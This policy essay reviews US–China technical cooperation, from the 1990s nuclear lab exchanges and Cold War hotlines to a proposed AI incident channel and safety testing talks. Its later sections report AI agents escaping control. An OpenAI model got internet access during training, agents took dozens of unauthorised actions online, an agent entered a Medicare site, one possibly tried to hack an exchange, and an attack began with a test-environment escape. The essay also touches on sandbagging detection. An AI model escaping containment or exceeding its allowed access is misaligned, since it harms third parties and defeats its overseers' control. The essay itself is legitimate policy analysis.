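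On 6 March The New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

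By then few people in Washington were ready to defend the exchanges. The programme was discreet, though not secret, and had produced little that a member of Congress was likely to read. By June 1998 its American scientists had given presentations at two international conferences and produced two studies, and Prindle wrote that they needed more ways to share what they had learned. The programme's most important supporter, the senior Energy Department official Charles Curtis, had left in 1997. The Stanford assessment, which described the precautions in detail, appeared in December 1999, long after the programme had stopped.

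More publicity might not have saved the programme. It could have attracted the same attack earlier, and a list of successful workshops would have done little to counter headlines about stolen warhead designs. But the programme's supporters needed at least an independent review to show Congress in 1999, and nobody had carried one out.

Civilian cooperation survived at a lower level under a 1997 agreement between the two governments on peaceful nuclear technology. The formal agreement may have helped it survive, but civilian work was also less sensitive and so easier to defend.

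The weapons academy still wanted to work with the Americans. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he supported resuming cooperation, but General Qian wanted a letter from a senior American official saying that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, persuaded his colleagues in the George W. Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". After several attempts he said the Chinese would just have to get over it.

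Qian would not give way, because the Cox report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists. The Chinese media had repeated its claims, and many people, including relatives of the scientists, came to believe that China's celebrated bomb builders had copied the Americans. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals, but Qian still wanted the Americans to put it in writing. The exchanges had also been kept so quiet that the Chinese public did not know what these scientists had contributed to them.

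Hu added that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 staff worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. Most of its scientists wanted to cooperate on basic physics. The Americans were therefore offering help with a subject that they considered safe but that was of little interest to most of the people they wanted to reach. The academy had also worked with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, mainly on science relevant to weapons, and in 2020 its president wrote to them about their deep friendship. The end of American contact therefore left the United States knowing less about the academy but did not isolate it.

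### The centre near Beijing

The two countries rebuilt their cooperation around civilian sites and avoided the term "lab-to-lab". *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a second joint demonstration of nuclear material management, in 2005. According to Hecker, American and Chinese specialists strengthened protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Olympics before the games began. The Chinese had at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to persuade them to take it more seriously.

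In January 2011 the governments agreed to set up a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. They planned laboratories, training rooms, and areas for testing alarms and other equipment, with the testing areas modelled largely on Sandia's. The center opened in March 2016, and Hecker calls it one of the most modern of its kind. Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, had suggested that the countries could also use it to exchange advice on protecting warheads, but cooperation stayed civilian.

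The centre is better evidence than the programme of the 1990s that technical cooperation can last. It had a formal agreement, a building and a use that both governments could explain to the public. But it avoided the question that had interested Agnew and Hecker most, which was whether Americans could help make Chinese nuclear weapons themselves safer.

In 2014, Hui Zhang called for the weapons laboratories to resume exchanges on less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The laboratories did not resume them, but some of the same people were already meeting through Stanford.

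### Stanford's work and the unofficial dialogue

Hecker had moved to Stanford in 2005. He made seven trips to North Korea between 2004 and 2010 and met Hu and his colleagues in Beijing after each one. Hecker could describe what he had seen at North Korean nuclear sites, and the Chinese could compare it with the early years of their own programme. He says this helped both governments judge what North Korea could do, though he admits that his assessments had little effect on American policy.

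A more regular series of technical workshops ran from 2014 to 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that the two sides first studied how terrorists might smuggle or use radioactive material. They then acted out attacks in tabletop exercises, which included students and younger specialists, and later turned to North Korea. The Chinese participants included staff from the weapons academy's centre for strategic studies, so the Americans again had some contact with the academy, under a university's name.

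The organisers largely avoided the problem of technology transfer by discussing what a security system had to do rather than how to build it. If someone tried to bring a radioactive source into a city by truck, for example, the group could discuss which routes to watch, how sensitive a detector needed to be and whom an operator should call, and leave each country to make its own detector. Brandt and Hecker judged such discussions more useful than engineering lessons because China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. They list new professional relationships and ideas for future work among the results, but no government policy. The covid-19 pandemic interrupted the workshops in 2020.

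Since 2018, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has also run a series of unofficial meetings jointly with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the state body that operates the Beijing centre. Experts met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026 to discuss new types of reactor, attacks on peaceful nuclear sites, and the use of AI to manage data and detect intruders. According to NTI (2026), competition between the two countries had by then "derailed" official work on nuclear security. NTI published the meeting's hosts, main speakers and subjects, so members of Congress who were suspicious of it could at least learn what it covered.

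The exchanges could come under attack again. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit US taxpayer-funded research. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that it "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report".

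## Hotlines and agreements to report incidents

Two governments can agree to warn each other of accidents even if neither would let the other's scientists into a weapons laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements during the Cold War, and the best of them kept working through some of the worst years of the rivalry. The United States and China also have crisis lines, but Chinese officials have often left them unanswered when Americans most wanted to talk. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could prove as durable as the best Cold War agreements, or Chinese officials could leave it unanswered too.

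### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling that he prayed the messenger carrying them would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line.

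The hotline carried text rather than speech, using teleprinters in the two capitals connected by a cable through northern Europe, with a radio link as backup. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other had time to translate carefully. Operators encrypted the messages with tapes of random characters, each used only once. A readable message therefore almost certainly came from the other capital, and neither government had to reveal how its secret codes worked. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

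The agreement didn't oblige leaders to send messages or answer them, but they did. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. American aircraft took off towards it from carriers in the Mediterranean, where Soviet ships were watching. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were in the air. An AI incident channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one government explain something alarming before the other draws its own conclusion.

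The hotline was less useful when the two sides disagreed about more than the facts. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter didn't believe.

### What the two sides had to report

The hotline agreement left it to leaders to decide when to write. An agreement of September 1971 listed events that each government had to report to the other:

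- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon;
- the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications;
- a planned missile launch beyond the country's own territory in the direction of the other country.

The first three required an immediate message, but only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The fourth required advance notice. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either government could offer information or ask for it.

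Governments have reported launches more readily than mistakes. In November 1979, training data in an American warning computer made it falsely show a massive Soviet attack. Brezhnev complained to Carter several days later, after newspapers had reported the alarm. Soviet officials kept Petrov's 1983 false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. It is debatable whether the agreement covered either case, since the fault lay in the country's own equipment and there were no real objects to report. Governments also have an obvious reason to hide a recent warning system failure from their main enemy.

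In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which were staffed around the clock and later handled notices of missile launches. Lawfare noted that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches through these centres during its invasion of Ukraine. Announcing a missile test does not embarrass the sender, but reporting most AI incidents would, because the sender would have to admit that something had gone wrong, as with a false alarm.

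### The navies' yearly review

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships. It also required captains to use set signals when they manoeuvred near each other. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, before diplomats had to get involved.

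Once a year, naval officers from the two countries met to review the incidents. If a captain ignored the rules, an admiral would probably have to explain it to the other navy. The officers kept the discussions largely out of the press, so they could admit a mistake without starting a public row. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, shot down a Korean airliner. By then, American officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters than in the late 1960s, though this may be partly because each navy had had years to learn what the other would tolerate.

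The agreement couldn't prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet waters without permission.

Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, and the US National Security Commission on AI have both proposed the 1972 agreement as a model, according to Ruhl. The commission suggested a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended extending existing US-Chinese agreements to uncrewed ships and aircraft, and finding a way to signal that an operator had lost control of one. Such a signal could warn a nearby captain faster than any message between the two governments.

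### After Chernobyl

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather conditions. It can mark some of these later details as confidential.

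The International Atomic Energy Agency passes the reports on, keeps a list of contact points and runs regular exercises. Neighbouring countries can also measure radiation themselves, which makes an accident harder to hide, but the country where it happened may still not admit it. In autumn 2017 laboratories across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility.

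The convention is a better model for an AI channel than the nuclear weapons agreements are, because it covers civilian accidents that cross borders. However, a runaway AI agent leaves no fallout that other countries could measure and trace to its source.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. Lim and Kok recalled that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two countries set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

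On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed without permission on Hainan Island. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who could discuss the incident. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

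The two countries already had an agreement meant to make such encounters safer, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. It set up regular talks between their armed forces but did not include detailed rules for ships and aircraft like those of 1972. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called it "evidently inadequate" after Chinese vessels confronted an American surveillance ship that year. China suspended the talks in 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*, officers later met in Honolulu for the first time since December 2021.

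The defence line appears to have worked at least once. In late 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese armed forces feared a surprise attack. Ruhl writes that General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, reportedly used the line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. But on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

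In 2020 the Americans called to offer reassurance that Chinese generals wanted. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 they called after events that had killed Chinese citizens or publicly embarrassed China. Chinese leaders may have stayed silent because they needed time to agree on an answer, or because they wanted to show their anger. They could have the same reasons not to answer after a serious AI accident.

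### The objection to crisis lines

Chinese officials also have an argument for their reluctance. American officials say some have compared setting up crisis lines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. An American captain who sails close to an island that China claims must consider that a collision might lead to fighting. If a phone call could reliably stop the fighting, the American government might order more such voyages. China would rather the ships stayed away, as its defence minister, Li Shangfu, said at a conference in Singapore in June 2023.

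China's reasoning is sound, but the policy doesn't seem to have worked. American ships and aircraft kept operating near China while the maritime talks were suspended and calls went unanswered, so China gave up a way to manage accidents without getting the United States to pull back.

The objection is weaker for AI. OpenAI's decisions about how to test its models don't depend on whether Bessent can telephone He Lifeng, and China can't keep a stray American AI agent out of its networks by ignoring a message. But a Chinese official could still worry that an American intelligence agency would break into a Chinese network and, if caught, use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. Americans could suspect the same of China. A government that reports an accident therefore needs to provide enough evidence for the other to check at least part of its account.

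### The cyber commitments of 2015

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its companies compete. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments also agreed to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and set up a hotline for requests that stalled.

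The American security company FireEye counted more than 60 network compromises a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private clients. Some groups may also have become harder to detect.

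The improvement didn't last. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions at American firms within weeks of the agreement, and by late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency had said publicly that China had broken its promise. The commitments probably reinforced a decline that had other causes. The public record contains little about the hotline.

A promise not to steal is harder to keep than a promise to report accidents, because stealing benefits the country that does it. But when an AI agent breaks into a company, officials will need to answer some of the same questions they face after a theft: who did it, whether a government was behind it, and whether the other side's explanation is true.

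### What a working AI channel needs

An agreement to report incidents needs a threshold. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, which leaves each government to decide what is serious. Huxiu reported that China wants reciprocity and does not want the United States to define the term alone. The 1971 agreement mostly avoided this problem by listing events. A list for AI could include an agent that has entered a network in the other country, a stolen frontier model, and an autonomous system that the other side's forces might mistake for an attacker. Governments could also report or ask about smaller events, as the 1971 agreement allowed.

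Each side needs named staff, with someone on duty at night, and their office has to receive information from companies as well as other ministries. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that governments would use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok identified the absence of private companies as another gap. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders would create "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

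AI can now imitate an official's voice and writing, and an uncontrolled AI agent in a government network might read, forge or block messages. The two offices would need equipment that doesn't depend on their ordinary networks, and they would need to authenticate messages with codes that officials have exchanged in person.

*Incident reporting*, an undated proposal, would have governments send a short summary within 48 hours, covering the type of failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects and the next steps. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. That would make officials more willing to send them, but a purely voluntary system would let a government stay silent about the worst cases. The proposal also asks for a model card, a technical description of the model. An urgent warning doesn't need one, and a company might refuse to give it to a rival's government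 to protect its secrets.

Regular tests of a hotline would show whether anyone answers. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended a permanent body with joint definitions, routine exchanges, notification procedures and a review after each incident. They modeled it on the maritime talks of 1998 because those had lasted. The record of those talks suggests that China would also suspend the AI body during a dispute, so the hotline should be able to run without it.

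EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify the staff, the threshold for an alert or what should happen after one. The two governments may have settled some of these points in private. They can reasonably keep the codes and telephone numbers secret, but companies can't report incidents if they don't know which ones they should report.

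The armed forces may end up with a separate hotline. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two sides had also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If an American drone lost contact with its operators near a Chinese warship, officials would need to know immediately which hotline to use.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity and autonomous weapons. They may be right about red lines, which would limit what each country does. But an agreement to report incidents need not include such limits. The 1971 US-Soviet list of events to report, for example, did not reduce either country's arsenal.

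### One incident, worked through

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent announced the American proposal for alerts, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI described the episode and its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

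The channel did not exist yet, and whether the incident would have qualified depends on the threshold for reporting. The table applies three possible thresholds and compares the result with the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Report an incident if | September event | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| it could lead to a war | No | Probably not |
| it could do serious harm in the other country | No sign of this | Yes, because many Chinese developers use the platform |
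| an AI system has escaped its operator's control | Yes | Yes |

The first threshold, borrowed from 1971, is too high for AI because it would probably miss even the Hugging Face attack. The third is too low. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. If one company produced dozens of alerts, Chinese officials might stop reading them carefully.

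The second threshold, which resembles the Chernobyl convention's, seems about right. Based on the facts OpenAI published, the September event did not need an urgent alert. It would have needed one if the company had been unable to stop the agent or had found signs that the agent had entered a Chinese network. A routine notice would still have been sensible, because OpenAI had lost control of agents two months earlier with much worse results.

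That judgement depends on the facts being complete. Kahn also reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented. If someone confirmed the attempt and the exchange had Chinese customers, a message might have been necessary after all.

OpenAI would have made the first decision, because it knew before any government did. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer, and these are the cases a foreign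 government would most want to hear about. OpenAI published the September event on 25 September, which was within its shortest deadline but much too late for a crisis.

Australia has already had to wait for a report of an AI incident. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken too long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays within the Australian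 government as well. Australia is a close American ally, so distrust between governments can't explain a wait of nearly three months.

After OpenAI, an American official would have had to decide whether to tell China, and no public document identifies that official. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 September, two days before Xi's visit to the White House, and the official might well have been tempted to wait until Xi had left. A fixed deadline would make it easier to send the message on time, because the Chinese would know that the Americans had not chosen the timing.

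The message itself could be short. If the company had checked each point, it might read:

> On 20 September an experimental AI agent at an American company gained limited access to the internet. The company has stopped it. No part of the US government directed it. We have found no sign that it entered a network in China. We have attached the internet addresses it used. Please tell us if you find activity from them. We will write again within 48 hours.

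The message doesn't name the model, describe its abilities or explain how it got out, so OpenAI could keep its secrets and nobody could use the text to repeat the escape. Chinese officials would have to take the Americans' word that no agency had directed the agent, but they could search Chinese network records for the addresses.

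## What each side could tell the other without helping it compete

Either country can warn the other about a runaway AI agent without revealing how the model works. Advice on preventing another escape is harder to share without helping the other compete, because knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability can show a developer how to produce that ability. American and Chinese officials may soon face this problem in the exchange on testing that Bessent expects.

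### How safety knowledge helps a rival

The RAND commentary of January 2025 gives an example from cybersecurity. To find out whether a model can break into networks, testers write a set of break-in tasks and a way to score each attempt. A developer who obtains the tasks can train a model on them, rewarding it every time it gets in.

Testers also need to know the most a model can do, since a determined criminal will try harder than an ordinary user. They look for instructions and extra training that bring out its best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. Some of these techniques improve models in general. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the instruction to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks and was later built into some developers' products.

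People can also reveal how advanced their country's AI is without describing any technique. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) treat this as a separate danger from spreading know-how. Chinese scientists may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at biology if an American colleague keeps bringing up AI-designed pathogens, or if they hear that a company has suddenly tightened its precautions.

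Some safety research gives less away. Guest and Williams suggest sharing ways to detect unusual behaviour in AI systems and to keep systems from different developers safe when they interact. A method for detecting strange behaviour in an agent doesn't make the agent more capable, but an engineer who explains the method in detail may have to describe the agent too.

### Four kinds of joint research

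Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, compared four kinds of research that rivals might do together:

- **Verification** means finding ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and definitions, such as an agreed meaning of "AI incident".
- **Infrastructure** means shared tools for safety research, from testing software to a jointly run data centre.
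- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

They rated each kind of cooperation for four risks. It might advance dangerous abilities worldwide, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might also expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Research | Advances abilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
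|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows. The main worry is that a government will push for standards that favor its own companies. Verification is also suitable, though a partner who helped write the checking software could leave in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

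These ratings are the researchers' judgements of the risks of cooperation, and they don't measure the benefits. That matters most for protocols, because a document that contains nothing new can't leak a secret but may not make anyone much safer. The ratings also average over very different projects. Joint testing, for example, would reveal little if it looked for false or biased answers but could reveal a great deal if it covered cyberattacks on power stations.

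### Where official documents overlap

Talks on a subject that is safe to discuss can still make little progress if one government doesn't care about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find shared concerns. The researchers read the documents in the original languages and sorted the subjects by whether the overlap was strong, moderate or weak. In both countries' documents they found concern about unreliable systems and about algorithms that people cannot understand, as well as support for consulting a wide range of groups and using AI itself to improve safety.

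The American documents have dated quickly. One was Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with models that could make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to acquire. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the same date as the first version of *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. That version deliberately left out subjects that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes, so its list is useful for finding an easy first topic but less useful for deciding what the two governments most need to discuss.

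Similar wording can also hide different aims, as it does with *anquan*. Kimmel warns that the same is true of "reliability" and "controllability".

### Proposals for a modest agenda

RAND thought it safer to avoid technical help and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. It pointed out that the United States could learn from this too. All three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. Chinese officials could explain which reports had proved useful, and whether companies had failed to report incidents, without describing any model.

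RAND also considered the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most American techniques anyway. It partly accepted this, but thought even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress sped up. The objection is stronger now that Chinese models are only months behind.

MacCarthy and Schonander would allow more technical discussion. In July 2026 they proposed regular meetings between experts from government agencies in both countries on a short list of dangers:

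- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors, such as faulty code, that could cause a disaster in essential systems.

The experts would compare how they test for these dangers and what they do to reduce them. Neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

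MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States shouldn't use the talks to offer chips in return for safety measures, press China to stop publishing model weights, or discuss Chinese access to American models. Access was already a source of tension because Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. The experts could still discuss how to keep safeguards working after a developer publishes a model's weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

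This agenda would protect the talks from the argument over chips that took over the Geneva meeting in 2024. But China would have to agree to leave chips out, and it may see little reason to attend if the Americans refuse to discuss what it wants most. The proposal also rules out any early agreement on when a developer should hold back a dangerous open-weight model. McGuire wants more, including modest limits on American AI and some on China's, though he agrees the talks shouldn't cover export controls.

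Two Tsinghua University researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, had suggested a different agenda before the Geneva meeting in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They saw some agreement on basic principles for military AI but expected better results from discussing the problems AI causes for society and its use against crime and terrorism.

Criminals and terrorists make a good subject because neither government has to admit that it is the danger. Kimmel's 13 respondents reached a similar view two years later. Their combined ratings for value and feasibility put the risks from non-state actors near the top, beside weapons of mass destruction and biological safeguards for models. But Wang and Zhu's interest in using AI to fight crime would worry many Americans, because software that helps the police find a terrorist can also help them find a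 dissident. American officials could more easily discuss how to keep models from helping criminals than how Chinese police could use AI to catch them.

### Why promises are harder to share than advice

None of these agendas requires inspections. Limits on what each country may build would require them, because each government would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a country refuses such inspections because the inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy defeat it. Scholars had usually blamed the fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a country can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

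They put the argument into a mathematical model of two countries, one that might build a weapon and one that wants to stop it. Let *t* be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

1. *t* must be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. Call this minimum *t*₁. It rises if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power or if the cheating country could finish it quickly.
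2. *t* must be low enough that the monitoring doesn't tempt the other country to attack or to arm itself using what it has learned. Call this maximum *t*₂. It falls if inspectors would see many other secrets along the way.

An agreement is possible only if the chance of detecting cheating that one side needs, *t*₁, is no greater than the chance the other can safely allow, *t*₂. Suppose the United States needs an 80 per cent chance of catching a forbidden Chinese training run, but China can't safely allow inspections that give it more than a 50 per cent chance. Then they can't agree, even if both would be better off with the limit and neither plans to cheat. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, then in the model the two countries could always reach a deal, however little they trusted each other.

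Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count the ships being built, so no country had to let inspectors in.

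AI looks like a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are small and resemble civilian products, and the same is true of AI models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that they see more secrets when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector checking one training run in a Chinese data centre might also learn which chips the company had, how it had obtained them and what the armed forces were doing in the same building.

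Some limits would be easier to check than others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while a small team can build a bomb at almost any military base. The largest AI training runs are more like reactors, since they need huge data centres, but anyone with a few chips can strip the safeguards from a published model. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposals for devices that would measure computing use without depending on the design of the chips. The devices are still at an early stage, but if they worked, they could raise the chance of catching a forbidden training run without showing inspectors much else.

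The United States can already check China's open-weight models without asking China's permission, since American and British testers can examine them freely. If China promised that the unmodified versions of its published models would refuse to help with pathogens, anyone could test the promise on the day of release. China would find it harder to check the same promise from an American company that keeps its weights private and blocks Chinese users. The United States would lose this advantage if China stopped its companies from publishing their best models.

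Coe and Vaynman probably underrate domestic politics, which they treat mainly as a result of the conflict between openness and security. Politicians attacked the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories without showing that the programme had leaked anything. But the attack was persuasive because people feared leaks, so it is hard to separate the role of politics from that of security.

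### One topic worked through: testing for biological misuse

The exchange of testing practices could begin with biological risks, which both governments recognise. In a typical test, biologists write questions about problems that would defeat a beginner. Testers put these to the model, often with its safeguards switched off and using techniques that bring out its best answers, then compare its score with that of human experts. In a more expensive version, they give two groups of people the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and measure how much it helps. If the result exceeds a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or delay the release.

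Guest and Williams thought governments could discuss how such testing is organised but would have good reason to withhold the technical details, because elicitation deliberately brings out the dangerous ability. The table applies this distinction to each part of the test.

| Part of the test | Tell the other side? | What the other side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes | See that the developer takes the danger seriously, and perhaps guess that its models are close to it |
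| Its purpose | Yes | Check whether its own tests cover the same danger |
| What happens after a failure | Yes | Copy the response or point out a gap in it |
| The score | Only in general terms | Estimate how capable the model is |
| The questions | No | Learn which steps are hardest and train a model on them |
| The correct answers | No | Use them as instructions |
| The elicitation methods | No | Get more dangerous help from its own models |

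Some of what the two sides could say is already public. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its thresholds and some results, so a Chinese official would give away little by confirming that it tests for biological misuse. Each side would learn more from hearing how a company responded to a failed test. An American official might explain that a company had found its model too helpful on biological questions, kept it from the public for two months, added a filter for such questions and tested it again. The Chinese official could ask who had the authority to stop the release, and whether the company had told the government.

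The Americans could ask what a Chinese developer does when a model fails a safety test but was meant to be released with open weights, which would let users remove its filter. If the Chinese side answered that nobody in China had the power to delay the release, the two sides would have found a gap in China's safeguards without discussing any pathogens.

In such an exchange, neither side could tell whether the other's test was any good. A developer that asked its model ten easy questions could truthfully say that it tested for biological misuse. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep the test questions private. In principle, one country's testers could use such an environment to examine the other's model. But both governments would first have to trust the environment, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

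Testers might learn more from each other by starting with tests for loss of control. Guest and Williams favoured sharing technical details of tests for whether a model can evade its operators, because they found it hard to see how a rival could use that ability as a weapon. Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the attack on Hugging Face began with an escape from a test environment. A test of whether a model can escape may therefore also measure how well it can attack. Experts could more safely compare ways of detecting a model that deliberately does badly on a test, although even these methods might help someone train a model that avoids detection.

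### What the talks would reveal about China

Some American supporters of the talks see gathering information as one of the main benefits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

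The nuclear laboratory exchanges support her claim, and AI talks could be useful in the same way. American officials can download many Chinese models, but they know much less about which ministry can stop a release or what Chinese leaders are told about the risks. Knowing this would help them judge whether China was likely to act on a warning.

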